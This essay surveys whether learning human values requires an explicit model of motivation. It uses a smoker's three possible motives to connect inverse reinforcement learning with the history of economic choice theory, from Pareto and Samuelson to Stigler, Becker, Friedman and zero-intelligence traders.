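# Does Learning Human Values Require an Explicit Model of Human Motivation?

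## What is a model of motivation, and what is it for?

A model of motivation, or motivational model, is an account of what moves a person to act and how that turns into action. People often use simple ones in everyday speech, as when they say that a man took his umbrella because he thought it would rain and he hates getting wet. Psychologists build larger ones from drives, habits, beliefs and characteristic mistakes. Economists have argued for a century over whether they need one, and for much of that time the prevailing theory of choice deliberately left psychology out.

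There is a similar argument in artificial intelligence, where researchers want to build systems that learn what people value, mostly from what people do, say and write. Some researchers use an explicit theory of how wants lead to actions to infer values from that evidence. Others train a large network on the evidence without stating a theory. Both groups face the economists' question of how far one can get without knowing why people behave as they do.

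### Maya's cigarettes

Maya says she wants to stop smoking, but she buys a packet of cigarettes every evening on her way home. Perhaps she understands the expense and the harm to her health, still prefers to smoke, and talks of stopping only because she wishes it were painless. Perhaps she would rather not smoke but gives in to temptation because the cigarette is close at hand and the harm is decades away. Or perhaps she underestimates the risk and would stop if she knew the facts.

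Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evening's packet gives Maya pleasure worth 10 after subtracting its price. If she prefers smoking, the later harm counts as 8 to her, and she comes out 2 ahead. If she underestimates the risk, the harm is really 12 but she believes it is 8, so she also expects to come out 2 ahead. If the explanation is temptation, she knows the harm is 12 but discounts everything in the future by 30%. In the evening, the pleasure is immediate and still counts as 10, while the harm counts as only 8.4, so she buys. In the morning, both are in the future, so she discounts the pleasure to 7 and the harm to 8.4, and plans not to buy. Economists call this kind of reversal time inconsistency.

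| | Prefers smoking | Gives way to temptation | Underestimates the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary evening | +2, buys | +1.6, buys | +2, buys |
| After a tax worth 3 | −1, stops | −1.4, stops | −1, stops |
| After a warning label that conveys the true harm | +2, buys | +1.6, buys | −2, stops |
| Offered, in the morning, a box that locks the packet away for the evening | refuses | accepts, if she foresees the evening | refuses |
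| Pleasure minus actual harm | +2 | −2 | −2 |

A shopkeeper who counts packets cannot tell the three Mayas apart, before or after the tax. But the tax leaves the Maya who prefers smoking worse off by 2 an evening, and the other two better off by the same amount. Helping the first Maya would mean leaving her alone. The tempted Maya could use the box or the tax, and the misinformed one needs an honest label.

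Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), distinguished quitting aids, which make it less unpleasant to go without, from self-control devices, which make smoking itself less attractive. Anyone might want a quitting aid such as a nicotine patch, but only a person who expects to act against her own plans has a reason to pay for a self-control device such as the box. Economists call such a person sophisticated, and they call someone naive if she is just as tempted but doesn't expect to give in. If Maya is naive, she will refuse the box and look like a contented smoker to an observer.

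Real smokers are about as hard to tell apart as the invented ones. In the standard economic model of addiction, smokers weigh the future consistently. Gruber and Köszegi altered it so that smokers give extra weight to the present. Both versions predict that smokers will cut down once a legislature enacts a tax rise, even before it takes effect. Smoking reports in American birth records showed such a fall, but the data were too coarse to distinguish the versions. But they imply different taxes. If smokers are consistent, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they give extra weight to the present, the best tax is at least a dollar a packet higher, because by Gruber and Köszegi's estimate each packet costs the smoker about $30 in lost life. Piccoli and Tiezzi have since derived a test that can tell consistent smokers from naive ones, and their data on Russian smokers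 did not reject consistency. This is some evidence against the naive version, but failing to reject consistency is weaker than confirming it, and the test does not cover sophisticated smokers.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) came closer to offering people the box. They had a bank in the Philippines offer 781 smokers a contract to deposit money for six months and lose it to charity unless a urine test then showed no nicotine. Eighty-three (11%) signed. In surprise tests a year after the offer, smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, although two thirds of those who signed failed to quit. Wallet cards with pictures of blackened lungs and rotten teeth, given to a separate group, had no significant effect.

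Ignorance may still explain some of the smoking, alongside temptation. Everyone in the trial, including the controls, also received a pamphlet on the dangers of smoking, so the cards worked more as a reminder than as new information. Fewer than half of the card holders interviewed a year later remembered the cards and knew where they were. Some of the 89% who declined the contract may have been naive, misinformed or short of cash rather than content to smoke. The people approached on the street probably included all three kinds of Maya: the contented, the tempted and the misinformed.

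### Three tasks

People use models of motivation for at least three purposes. The first is to predict aggregate outcomes, such as how many packets of cigarettes a city's shops will sell after a tax rise. The second is to predict one person's choices, such as whether Maya will buy on Thursday or take the box. The third is to work out what a person values, such as whether Maya experiences an evening without cigarettes as a loss or a relief.

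A model can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. All three accounts of Maya get the direction of sales right. A record of her past evenings predicts Thursday very well, but no one offered her a box on any of those evenings, so we need some idea of why she buys to forecast her answer. Even if we could perfectly forecast everything she will do, we still wouldn't know whether she is glad of it.

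Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate that last gap with an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, which he has controlled by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that he finishes every bag and orders bigger ones. Its forecast of what he will eat is correct, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander can't interpret the time an echo takes to return without the physics of sound in water, and in the same way a purchase or a click is evidence about a state of mind only to someone who knows how such states turn into behaviour. They argue that more data improves the forecast but doesn't solve the problem of inferring the state of mind.

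Self-control is only one source of the gap. A hospital wants radiologists' considered judgement, but an algorithm trained on their X-ray diagnoses learns what they say, including what they say when tired. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start.

The argument has a weakness. By "preferences" Kleinberg and colleagues mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they grant that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. The commander can use physics to locate the rock, but there is no comparable science for settling whether morning Maya's or evening Maya's wishes count. Somebody has to assume an answer. An assumption of this kind, about what counts as a person's real value and what counts as a mistake, is a normative assumption.

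### Preferences, rewards and planners

Economists and computer scientists use different terms to describe motivation. A preference is one person's ranking of options. Maya, for example, may rank smoking above abstaining, or the reverse. There is dispute over whether a ranking is a state of mind or merely a summary of choices. Utility is a number attached to each option so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. AI's close equivalent is the reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much the person values it. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour.

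The three Mayas have the same pattern of purchases, but each has a different combination of reward function and planner. One has a competent planner and a reward function that favours smoking. The tempted Maya's reward function favours abstaining, but her planner discounts the future. The misinformed Maya's reward function also favours abstaining, and her planner is competent but works from a false belief.

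*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls a model that predicts choices from preferences a forward model, and one that infers needs and desires from behaviour an inverse model. People use inverse models constantly. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give the example of a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. An onlooker immediately starts guessing why, perhaps because of an errand or a change of mind. Baker and colleagues treat the guess as a calculation in which the onlooker assumes that the woman plans more or less rationally, works out how likely her movements would be under each possible goal, and combines that with how plausible each goal was beforehand.

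Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine version, in which a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to be a demonstration of a task. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that comparing two options, pushing a robot aside, or switching it off can each count as a choice that gives evidence about what the person values. By that reasoning, Maya's remark that she wants to stop is evidence, as are her purchases. The inference is still hard. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes the problem as famously underspecified, and a mathematical proof confirms that behaviour alone, however much of it one collects, fits many different sets of values.

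### How much model, and who can read it

Models of a person range from no model to something as detailed as a psychology textbook. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a study of robot cars that share a road with human drivers, describes three approaches at the simpler end. A robot can learn what to do by trial and error, without modeling the driver. It can treat the driver as a black box and predict the next swerve from previous ones. Or it can assume that the driver is pursuing some reward and try to learn what that reward is. In Maya's case, the first would be a shop that learns how many packets to stock, and the second a program that predicts from her past purchases that she will buy at six o'clock. The third would be the familiar economic assumption that people choose what they prefer.

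More detailed models allow for human error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person by a set of utilities, a set of possibly false beliefs, a discount rate for future rewards, a type (consistent, naive or sophisticated) and an amount of random noise. This description covers all three Mayas, and the program can compare how likely each one is.

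*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) calls for a still richer model. Economists find a bare preference ranking useful because it requires no reasons, but Sotala argues that a definition of human values needs them. A ranking cannot represent an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it, or account for the finding that wanting a thing and liking it depend on different processes in the brain. It also gives no guidance when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the courts could sensibly restrict that right only because they had some idea what it was for. Sotala's own proposal, parts of which he offers as preliminary conjecture, ties values to concepts that carry an emotional charge from past rewards. The drawback of a richer model is that each added part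 provides one more way to explain the same purchases.

How detailed a model is doesn't determine whether people can read it. An explicit model has parts (wants, beliefs, errors) that someone has stated and others can inspect. An implicit model is stored in a network's learned parameters. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes networks that take in observations of a person and represent that person's mental state as a hidden vector, a list of unlabeled numbers. Such a network may well capture irrational habits that no theorist has written down, but people can't tell whether it treats Maya as tempted or as misinformed just by inspecting it.

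Some recent systems combine explicit and implicit models of motivation. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI assistants attend to what users do but ignore why, so an assistant will keep doing homework for a student who wants to learn the subject. Their system uses a language model to group observations of a user over several days and write out the motive that might connect them, along with the supporting evidence. People rated its conclusions much deeper than those of an earlier method (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3) but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though Zhao and colleagues do not regard the difference in accuracy as a sacrifice. The conclusions are explicit, so a user can read one and object to it, but the knowledge of people used to produce them remains implicit in the language model.

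### The Boltzmann rule

Most work on inferring rewards uses a planner only slightly more forgiving than perfect rationality. People choose better options more often, but not always. The Boltzmann rule, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces back to Luce's work of 1959, makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(beta × value). To turn that into an actual probability, one divides by the sum over all the options:

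P(option) = exp(beta × value of the option) ÷ sum of exp(beta × value) over every option

Beta sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options have values 1 and 0, then at beta 0 both have weight 1, and the person is equally likely to pick either. At beta 1 the weights are 2.72 and 1, so the person picks the better option about 73% of the time. At beta 3 the weights are 20.1 and 1, and the person picks the better option about 95% of the time. As beta grows without limit, the error rate approaches zero. A person who follows the rule is called Boltzmann-rational.

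Convenience explains some of the rule's popularity, and the rule also has a psychological interpretation. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a slightly modified version describes the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent and has limited energy to spend on finding out which option is good. But the rule has an old flaw. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose Maya is equally inclined to buy a packet or walk on. If a second, identical packet is added to the shelf, the rule raises her chance of buying from a half to two thirds.

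The kind of error matters more for inferring values. Boltzmann errors are random, and worse errors are rarer, while Maya's lapse, if it is a lapse, comes every evening at six. Suppose she buys on 95% of evenings. An observer who assumes a beta of 3 concludes that she values smoking over abstaining by about 1, and one who assumes a beta of 1 puts the difference at about 3. Any positive beta implies that she prefers smoking, so neither observer can conclude that she would rather not smoke.

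Evans and colleagues applied a richer planner to a case of this kind. Their simulated diner passes a doughnut shop and a vegetarian café on three occasions and ends up at the doughnut shop on two of them. A model that treats mistakes only as random noise infers that the diner prefers doughnuts. Their own model, which allows for temptation and takes the diner's routes into account, gives a 0.59 probability that the diner prefers the café.

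## Why did economists remove motives from the theory of choice?

The economists who first wrote the theory of choice as mathematics started from a motive. William Stanley Jevons, in 1871, described economics as a calculus of pleasure and pain. Ten years later Francis Edgeworth pictured man as a pleasure machine, and he took his psychology from the laboratories of his day. Drakopoulos and Katselidis (2017), in *The Relationship between Psychology and Economics*, give a formula that Edgeworth had adapted in 1877 from Gustav Fechner, who studied how sensation grows with stimulus:

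pleasure = k × (f(stimulus) − f(threshold))

Here k is a person's capacity for pleasure, the threshold is the weakest stimulus that gives any pleasure, and f rises more and more slowly as the stimulus grows. If k is 1, the threshold is 1 and f is the square root, stimuli of 4, 9 and 16 would give pleasures of 1, 2 and 3. Each extra unit of pleasure requires a larger increase in the stimulus than the one before, so a buyer eventually gets more pleasure by spending the money on something else.

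Economists had no instrument for measuring k or f, though Edgeworth wished for one and called it a hedonimeter, so they had to rely on introspection. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, points out that nineteenth-century scientists generally accepted introspection as a form of observation, but early twentieth-century scientists did not. This allowed critics of hedonism, the doctrine that people act to gain pleasure and avoid pain, to attack the theory of demand as well. The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky concluded in 1915 that economics needed to become independent of psychological assumptions.

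Hands doubts that the early theory was as psychological as its vocabulary suggests. Jevons pictured pleasures and pains as forces that tip a balance automatically, without deliberation, which is closer to physiology than to an account of how a person decides.

### From feelings to rankings

Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist at Lausanne, found a way to do without the measurement. Mornati (2020), in *Vilfredo Pareto*, traces it to a talk that Pareto prepared for a student association in December 1898. Suppose a person holds two goods, a and b, and can swap one for the other. In the older theory he stops swapping when the pleasure from a little more of one exactly offsets the pleasure he loses with a little less of the other:

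φa × dqa + φb × dqb = 0

Here dqa and dqb are the small changes in the two quantities, and φa and φb are the pleasure that each good adds per unit. Pareto agreed that nobody can measure φa or φb. But everyone can tell whether a swap leaves them better off, worse off or neither. Any index that rises when a person is better off and falls when they are worse off will peak at the same point as their pleasure, so an economist can find that point without measuring pleasure.

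Pareto soon dropped pleasure from the starting point as well. Edgeworth had started with pleasure and derived indifference curves, the sets of combinations among which a person has no preference. Pareto started with the curves, which can be found by asking a person which combinations of bread and wine are all the same to him, without asking why. He imagined recording the answers in a book, with one page for each set of equally good combinations and the pages in order of preference. Obstacles such as prices rule out some combinations, and the person chooses one from the best page still available to him. The page numbers are arbitrary as long as they preserve the order. Pareto wrote that the individual may then disappear, provided he leaves this photograph of his tastes.

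Maya could fill in such a book. In the evening, all three versions of her would put the packet on a better page than the money it costs. In the morning, the tempted Maya would fill in a different book, and Pareto's procedure has no rule for choosing between the two books.

John Hicks and Roy Allen turned the ranking into a full theory of demand in 1934. Suppose a buyer scores baskets by multiplying loaves by bottles, so that 3 loaves and 6 bottles (18) beat 4 of each (16). If loaves cost 2, bottles cost 1 and the buyer has 12 to spend, the buyer chooses 3 loaves and 6 bottles. With that basket, the buyer would trade bottles for bread at a rate of two to one, which matches the prices because a loaf costs as much as two bottles. Economists call the buyer's own rate the marginal rate of substitution. When prices change, the two rates match at a different basket, and the baskets chosen at each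 set of prices make up the buyer's demand.

Squaring all the scores, or taking their logarithms, doesn't change which basket the buyer takes, but it does change how much pleasure each loaf seems to add. With 6 bottles in hand, each extra loaf adds a constant 6 to the original score, increasing amounts to the squared score, and decreasing amounts to the logarithm. These purchases therefore cannot confirm or refute the law that each loaf gives less pleasure than the one before. Hicks and Allen needed only a weaker condition, that a buyer with more loaves will give up fewer bottles for another loaf. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes Hicks and Allen's verdict on Pareto, that observable conduct is enough to construct a scale of preferences but not to derive one particular utility function from it.

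### Robbins hands the question to psychologists

Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defended this division of labour. He left psychologists, or perhaps physiologists, to explain why people attach particular values to particular things. Economists, he argued, need to know only that different possibilities offer different incentives and that people can rank these by strength. He considered this too familiar to need controlled experiments.

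He argued, partly from history, that economists had lost nothing essential. Carl Menger and Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in Vienna, had developed the same theory of value without hedonism, so Jevons's passages on pleasure must have been incidental to it. He also thought that a science based on a particular psychology would be vulnerable to changes in fashion, and that every five years or so somebody could announce that economists must start again.

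But Robbins did not want to remove the mind from economics. He called behaviourism a "queer cult", and after critics accused his first edition of being behaviourist, he rewrote much of the chapter for the second edition in 1935. There he argued that people understand words such as "choice" and "preference" from inner experience, and that nobody can define an end, the thing a person is trying to achieve, by outward behaviour alone. His argument from prices is harder to dismiss. What people will pay today depends partly on what they expect to pay later, and an observer cannot see their expectations. The American smokers who cut down before a tax rise illustrate this point well.

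Robbins thus gave up explaining why a person ranks things as she does, but he still treated her ranking and her beliefs about the future as real states of mind. Economists still argue over that position, and they now also dispute brain scans and survey answers.

### From rankings to choices

Pareto's book relies on what people report, because a purchase cannot show that a buyer is indifferent. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases alone, a method he later named revealed preference. Its basic consistency condition, the weak axiom, says that if a buyer chooses basket A when a different basket B costs no more than A, the buyer will not choose B on another occasion when A costs no more than B.

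Suppose a shopper buys packets of coffee and tea on two trips. The basket (4, 1) is four packets of coffee and one of tea, and (1, 4) is the reverse.

| | Price of coffee, tea | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) | Shopper takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | 2, 1 | 9 | 6 | (4, 1) |
| Second trip | 1, 2 | 6 | 9 | (1, 4) |

On the first trip, the shopper buys (4, 1) even though another basket would have cost 3 less, which reveals a preference for (4, 1). On the second trip, the shopper passes over (4, 1) even though it would have cost 3 less. No fixed ranking in which more is better can explain both choices.

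Checking purchases in pairs can miss inconsistent choices. A buyer might take A over B, B over C and C over A without contradicting himself in any pair. Heufer (2009), in *Essays on Revealed Preference*, proves that such cycles can have any length when there are more than two goods, but that the weak axiom rules them all out when there are only two.

A finite record of purchases and prices is consistent if it contains no cycle in which the buyer could have afforded the next basket at each purchase and, at the last, could have bought the first basket for less than they spent. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a record is consistent if and only if there is a utility function that rises with the quantity of each good and that every purchase maximises within its budget. The function can always be chosen to have no jumps and never show increasing returns.

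Afriat's proof also supplies a way to find the function. Give each purchase i a score uᵢ and a positive weight λᵢ so that, for every pair of purchases i and j,

uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × (cost of basket i at prices j − cost of basket j at prices j)

The shopper above passed over a basket that was cheaper by 3 both times, so the conditions become u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible with positive weights, and therefore no utility function fits both choices.

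A thriftier shopper spends 6 on each trip and buys four packets of whichever drink is cheap. The other basket would now cost 3 more each time, so with both weights at 1, the scores can differ by up to 3 in either direction. A function that fits her choices can score the coffee basket higher, the tea basket higher, or both the same, so we cannot tell which basket she prefers even though her choices are perfectly consistent.

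Economists can infer even less about motives from the test. Passing it means that some ranking would account for the purchases, and a person might pass by thinking carefully, by habit or by following her doctor's shopping list. If prices never change, every record of purchases passes, however erratic, because it fits a ranking that puts more expensive baskets higher. Maya pays the same price every evening, so her purchases pass whether she is contented, tempted or misinformed.

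A failure is no easier to interpret. The inconsistent shopper bought mostly the more expensive drink on both trips. Perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of quality, wants to impress somebody, had guests who drink tea, or didn't look at the prices. Some of these are mistakes, and others are reasonable motives that the list of packets leaves out.

Historians disagree about how much psychology Samuelson meant to remove from the theory of choice. Hands regards the 1938 paper as a real attempt at a behaviourist theory, from which Samuelson later retreated. Moscati argues in *Not a behaviorist* (2019) that Samuelson favoured ordinal utility, the theory of rankings, from about mid-1938, and that his reputation as a committed behaviourist is misleading.

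### What economists gained and lost

Without motives in the theory, economists no longer had to measure feeling, and the theory of demand no longer depended on hedonism being true. The theory also became more general, because it could apply to a miser or to a parent buying school shoes without an argument about whether both were seeking pleasure. And anyone with prices and receipts could check whether a person's purchases were consistent with it.

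One loss was the ability to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. If anyone had been able to measure Edgeworth's units, an economist could have added up the pleasure of rich and poor and recommended taxes accordingly. Robbins objected that introspection does not let A measure what is going on in B's mind, and he classed such comparisons as value judgements. The change to rankings was not the only reason for this loss, however. Jevons had already written in 1871 that every mind is inscrutable to every other, but still built his theory of individual choice on pleasure.

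Levy and Peart think that sympathy disappeared too. Edgeworth had allowed for a bargainer who maximises his own pleasure plus some fraction of the other party's. As the fractions grow, the range of bargains that the two might strike narrows towards the one that maximises their total pleasure. Levy and Peart note that ordinary people easily compare one person's pleasure with another's, whatever economists think of the scientific standing of such comparisons, and that decades of experiments have shown the problems with leaving out sympathy and the expectation of reciprocity. Pareto's theory allows for generosity, since a person's ranking can include a friend's dinner, but it gives no reason to expect generosity or to expect it to depend on how the friend behaved last week.

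Economists also gave up a way to call a choice a mistake. Pareto mocked the philosopher Herbert Spencer for trying to show that people gain more pleasure by attending to the pleasure of others. He argued that a man who has tried giving half his chicken to a neighbour, and preferred eating the whole bird, is the sole judge of what he likes. This is a good argument about chicken because the man has tried both options, but it is weaker for cigarettes because much of the harm comes decades later.

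### Where the theory applies, and why tastes should hold still

Pareto accepted psychology as a science but wanted economics to stand on its own, as the Theopolis Institute's *Psychology and Economics* (2018) recounts. Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, treat his move as a choice of programme, in which he set up economics as a separate science of rational choice. Nobody had shown the earlier psychology to be useless, and Edgeworth's version had kept up with laboratory research. Bruni and Sugden argue that the programme left modern defenders of rational choice with two problems. These defenders need a defensible account of where the theory applies and a reason to assume that preferences are stable and consistent.

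Pareto addressed the theory's scope by arguing that people repeat many of their choices constantly, and that this regularity makes a science of choice possible. He also came to distinguish logical from non-logical actions. An action is logical, roughly, if it suits its purpose both in fact and in the person's own opinion. An essay in Liberty Matters (2018) connects this distinction to his quarrel with the philosopher Benedetto Croce, after which Pareto conceded that "something else" affects economic life. The theory becomes circular if economists exclude choices because they look inconsistent, since no choice could then count against it.

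Repetition helps somewhat on its own, because people who buy a thing often learn what it costs and how much they like it. Some modern economists similarly say that people discover their preferences through experience in markets. But what people learn depends on the feedback they get. Maya has had thousands of evenings to learn how a cigarette tastes, but she has not learned from any of them what smoking does to her lungs over thirty years.

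Stability matters because the consistency test compares choices made at different times. If the coffee drinker may have come to prefer tea between trips, her two purchases need not be inconsistent, and with enough changes of taste any record of choices passes the test. Yet an economist who does not ask why people want things has little basis for predicting that they will want the same things next month. Consistency at a single time is also less obvious than Robbins supposed. Psychologists have found that people will choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down.

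### Stigler and Becker put the content back

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed assuming that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. Economists had tended to abandon a problem once they had traced it to a difference in tastes. Stigler and Becker wanted them to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes.

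To make this plausible they moved tastes one step back from the shop. People do not want concert tickets or heroin as such. They want "commodities" such as music appreciation or euphoria, which they produce for themselves out of purchased goods, time and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at it, and Stigler and Becker call the accumulated skill consumption capital. It enters what they call the shadow price, the full cost to the listener of one more unit of appreciation:

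shadow price = hourly wage ÷ appreciation gained from an extra hour − value of future time saved

As a listener's skill grows, an hour of music yields more appreciation. The price of appreciation therefore tends to fall, at least while she is young, and she consumes more of it. Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, had described such a listener as acquiring a stronger taste for music.

Harmful addiction works in reverse. Using heroin today reduces the euphoria that a dose will give later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 dose at first gives 10 units of euphoria and later only 5, so that the price of a unit rises from $1 to $2. A user who cuts down from 10 units to 8 now needs 1.6 doses instead of one. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his taste for euphoria hasn't changed. If he had cut down to 4 units, he would need only 0.8 of a dose. Stigler and Becker conclude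 that addicts' insensitivity to price causes their growing use, whereas others had thought it was the result.

This is a model of motivation, even though it is written in terms of capital and prices. It makes claims about what people ultimately want and how past experience changes the means of getting it, and a psychologist would recognise the fall in euphoric capital as tolerance. One weakness, which Pareto's ranking avoided, is that nobody can observe the capital directly. Whenever behaviour changes, an economist can therefore keep the assumption of stable tastes by supposing that some hidden stock has changed instead.

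Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis could not be proved directly. They asked readers to judge it by whether it yields more useful results than the alternative, much as Milton Friedman had defended unrealistic assumptions by the predictions they produced. Its useful results include the predictions that a tax will affect addicts' use of a harmful good relatively little and their use of a beneficial good more, and that educated people will listen to more of the music that education helps them appreciate. Stigler and Becker also said they would welcome an explanation, from any discipline, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

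The assumption also has consequences for policy. Stigler and Becker reason that a heroin user who has accurately foreseen the damage is better off with the drug than he would be if someone prevented him from using it. By the same reasoning, a ban on cigarettes would make the contented Maya worse off. The reasoning does not apply to the misinformed Maya, who did not accurately foresee the harm. The assumption excludes the tempted Maya altogether, because they hold that a person with truly stable tastes does not discount the future at all.

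## Can a theory be wrong about motives and right about markets?

Stigler and Becker asked readers to judge their theory by its results. Milton Friedman, their colleague at the University of Chicago, had given the best-known argument for doing so a generation earlier. According to the theory of the firm, a business expands output until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. But when economists asked businessmen in the late 1930s and 1940s how they set prices, the businessmen answered that they worked out their average cost and added a margin. Critics concluded that the theory was false.

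Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that the critics had used the wrong test. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the kind of facts it was designed to explain. The theory of the firm was designed to explain prices and quantities, so a manager's account of his own reasoning cannot refute it. Friedman thought that asking managers for their reasons was about as good a test as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long, though he allowed that the answers might suggest new theories.

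### Falling balls, leaves and billiards

Friedman's main example was the physical law that an object dropped in a vacuum falls ½ × g × t² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. The formula works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, even though the air presses on the ball at about 15 pounds per square inch. It fails for a feather in the same air, and for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, where the air is thinner. People can't tell from the pressure alone whether the formula will work, so they have to try it. Friedman counted the list of circumstances in which it works as part of the theory.

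He then imagined a theory that leaves arrange themselves around a tree as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight it could get, knew the relevant physics and could move instantly to any free spot. The theory correctly predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, unless something shades that side. Leaves don't know physics, but they grow better in the sun, which has the same effect. Similarly, we could predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he solves complicated equations before each one. He doesn't, but he wouldn't be an expert unless his shots came out much as the equations require.

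Claims of this kind are as-if assumptions, which describe people's behaviour as if they followed some rule, whether or not they do. Friedman applied the idea to firms. A manager may set prices by habit, guesswork or rule of thumb. Firms whose prices come close to maximising profit grow, while the others lose money and eventually close. An economist who assumes that firms maximise profit will therefore be roughly right about the firms that remain.

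Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition would eliminate firms that made bad decisions, even if managers decided at random. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of guides to economists' ideas, concludes from his work that economists needn't assume that firms maximise profit, because they can predict what the surviving firms will do without that assumption. Alchian imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the traffic appears to move too, though no driver has changed course. Someone who knows where the petrol is can predict where the traffic will be, but can't tell from this which road a particular motorist will take or where she wanted to go.

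Competition puts much less pressure on consumers than on firms to correct their mistakes. A shop that misjudges its prices may close, but Maya can misjudge cigarettes for thirty years and keep buying them.

### Buyers who choose at random

Gary Becker found a different reason why consumers' motives might not matter. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), he supposed that buyers choose at random among all the baskets of goods that use up exactly the money they have. On average, they still buy less of a good when its price rises.

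Suppose a buyer has 100 to spend on two goods, A and B, which both cost 1. She is equally likely to buy any amount of A from 0 to 100, so the average is 50. If the price of A rises to 2, she can afford at most 50, and the average falls to 25. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*, gives the general formula:

average amount of A = average share of income spent on A × income ÷ price of A

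Part of the fall from 50 to 25 happens because the price rise has made the buyer poorer, so economists use a stricter test in which they raise her income until she can afford the old average basket again. Fifty units of each good now cost 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150. With 150 to spend, she can buy anything from 0 to 75 units of A. She buys 37.5 on average, a quarter less than before, even though she could still buy 50.

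Someone who saw only the averages would take them for the choices of a careful shopper. They match what a person would buy if they scored baskets by multiplying the two quantities, like the buyer in the example of Hicks and Allen's theory. With 12 to spend, loaves at 2 and bottles at 1, that buyer chooses 3 loaves and 6 bottles, and random buyers average the same amounts.

Individual buyers look much less careful. Peck (2004) simulated random buyers with 100 each to spend in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*. When the price halved from 2 to 1, the average purchase rose from about 23 units to 43, but 4 of the 14 buyers whose choices he lists bought less. Under the stricter test, even the average of ten buyers contradicted Becker's prediction after one of the price changes, while the average of fifty matched it. Becker's argument therefore applies to crowds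 and gives no reason to expect Maya herself to buy less after a tax.

Peck also notes that the random choices must keep to the same pattern when prices and incomes change. Suppose buyers take a high price as a sign of quality. If the rise to 2 led them to spend an average of more than two thirds of their 150 on A, instead of half, they would buy more than 50 units, and the prediction would fail. So an economist who relies on Becker's result still makes the mild assumption about motives that a higher price does not itself make people want the good much more.

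Israel Kirzner, another economist, objected at the time that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, explains that Becker's consumers take prices as given. But somebody has to change a price when there is a shortage. Kirzner therefore concluded, according to the online economics library Econlib, that at least some people in the market must be acting purposefully.

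### Traders who bid at random

Three decades later, Gode and Sunder built a market in which random offers also set the prices. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), they replaced human traders with simple computer programs in a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask.

Sunder (2023) writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that the work began in a course he taught on computerised trading. His students, mostly studying for MBAs, traded an unnamed good as six buyers and six sellers. He privately told each buyer what each unit was worth to them and each seller what each unit would cost. Supply and demand met at a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties. Gode and Sunder then ran the same market with twelve copies of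 a one-line program. As a seller, the program offered to sell at a random price between the unit's cost and $200. As a buyer, it bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value. It had no memory, did not learn, and was restricted only from making offers that would lose money.

The programs' prices varied more than the students' but ended up near the predicted level. Gode and Sunder also measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a buyer values a unit at $100 and it costs the seller $60, their trade creates a gain of $40, whatever price they agree on. The random programs achieved around 99% of the possible gains, about the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and found many, but none that changed the result.

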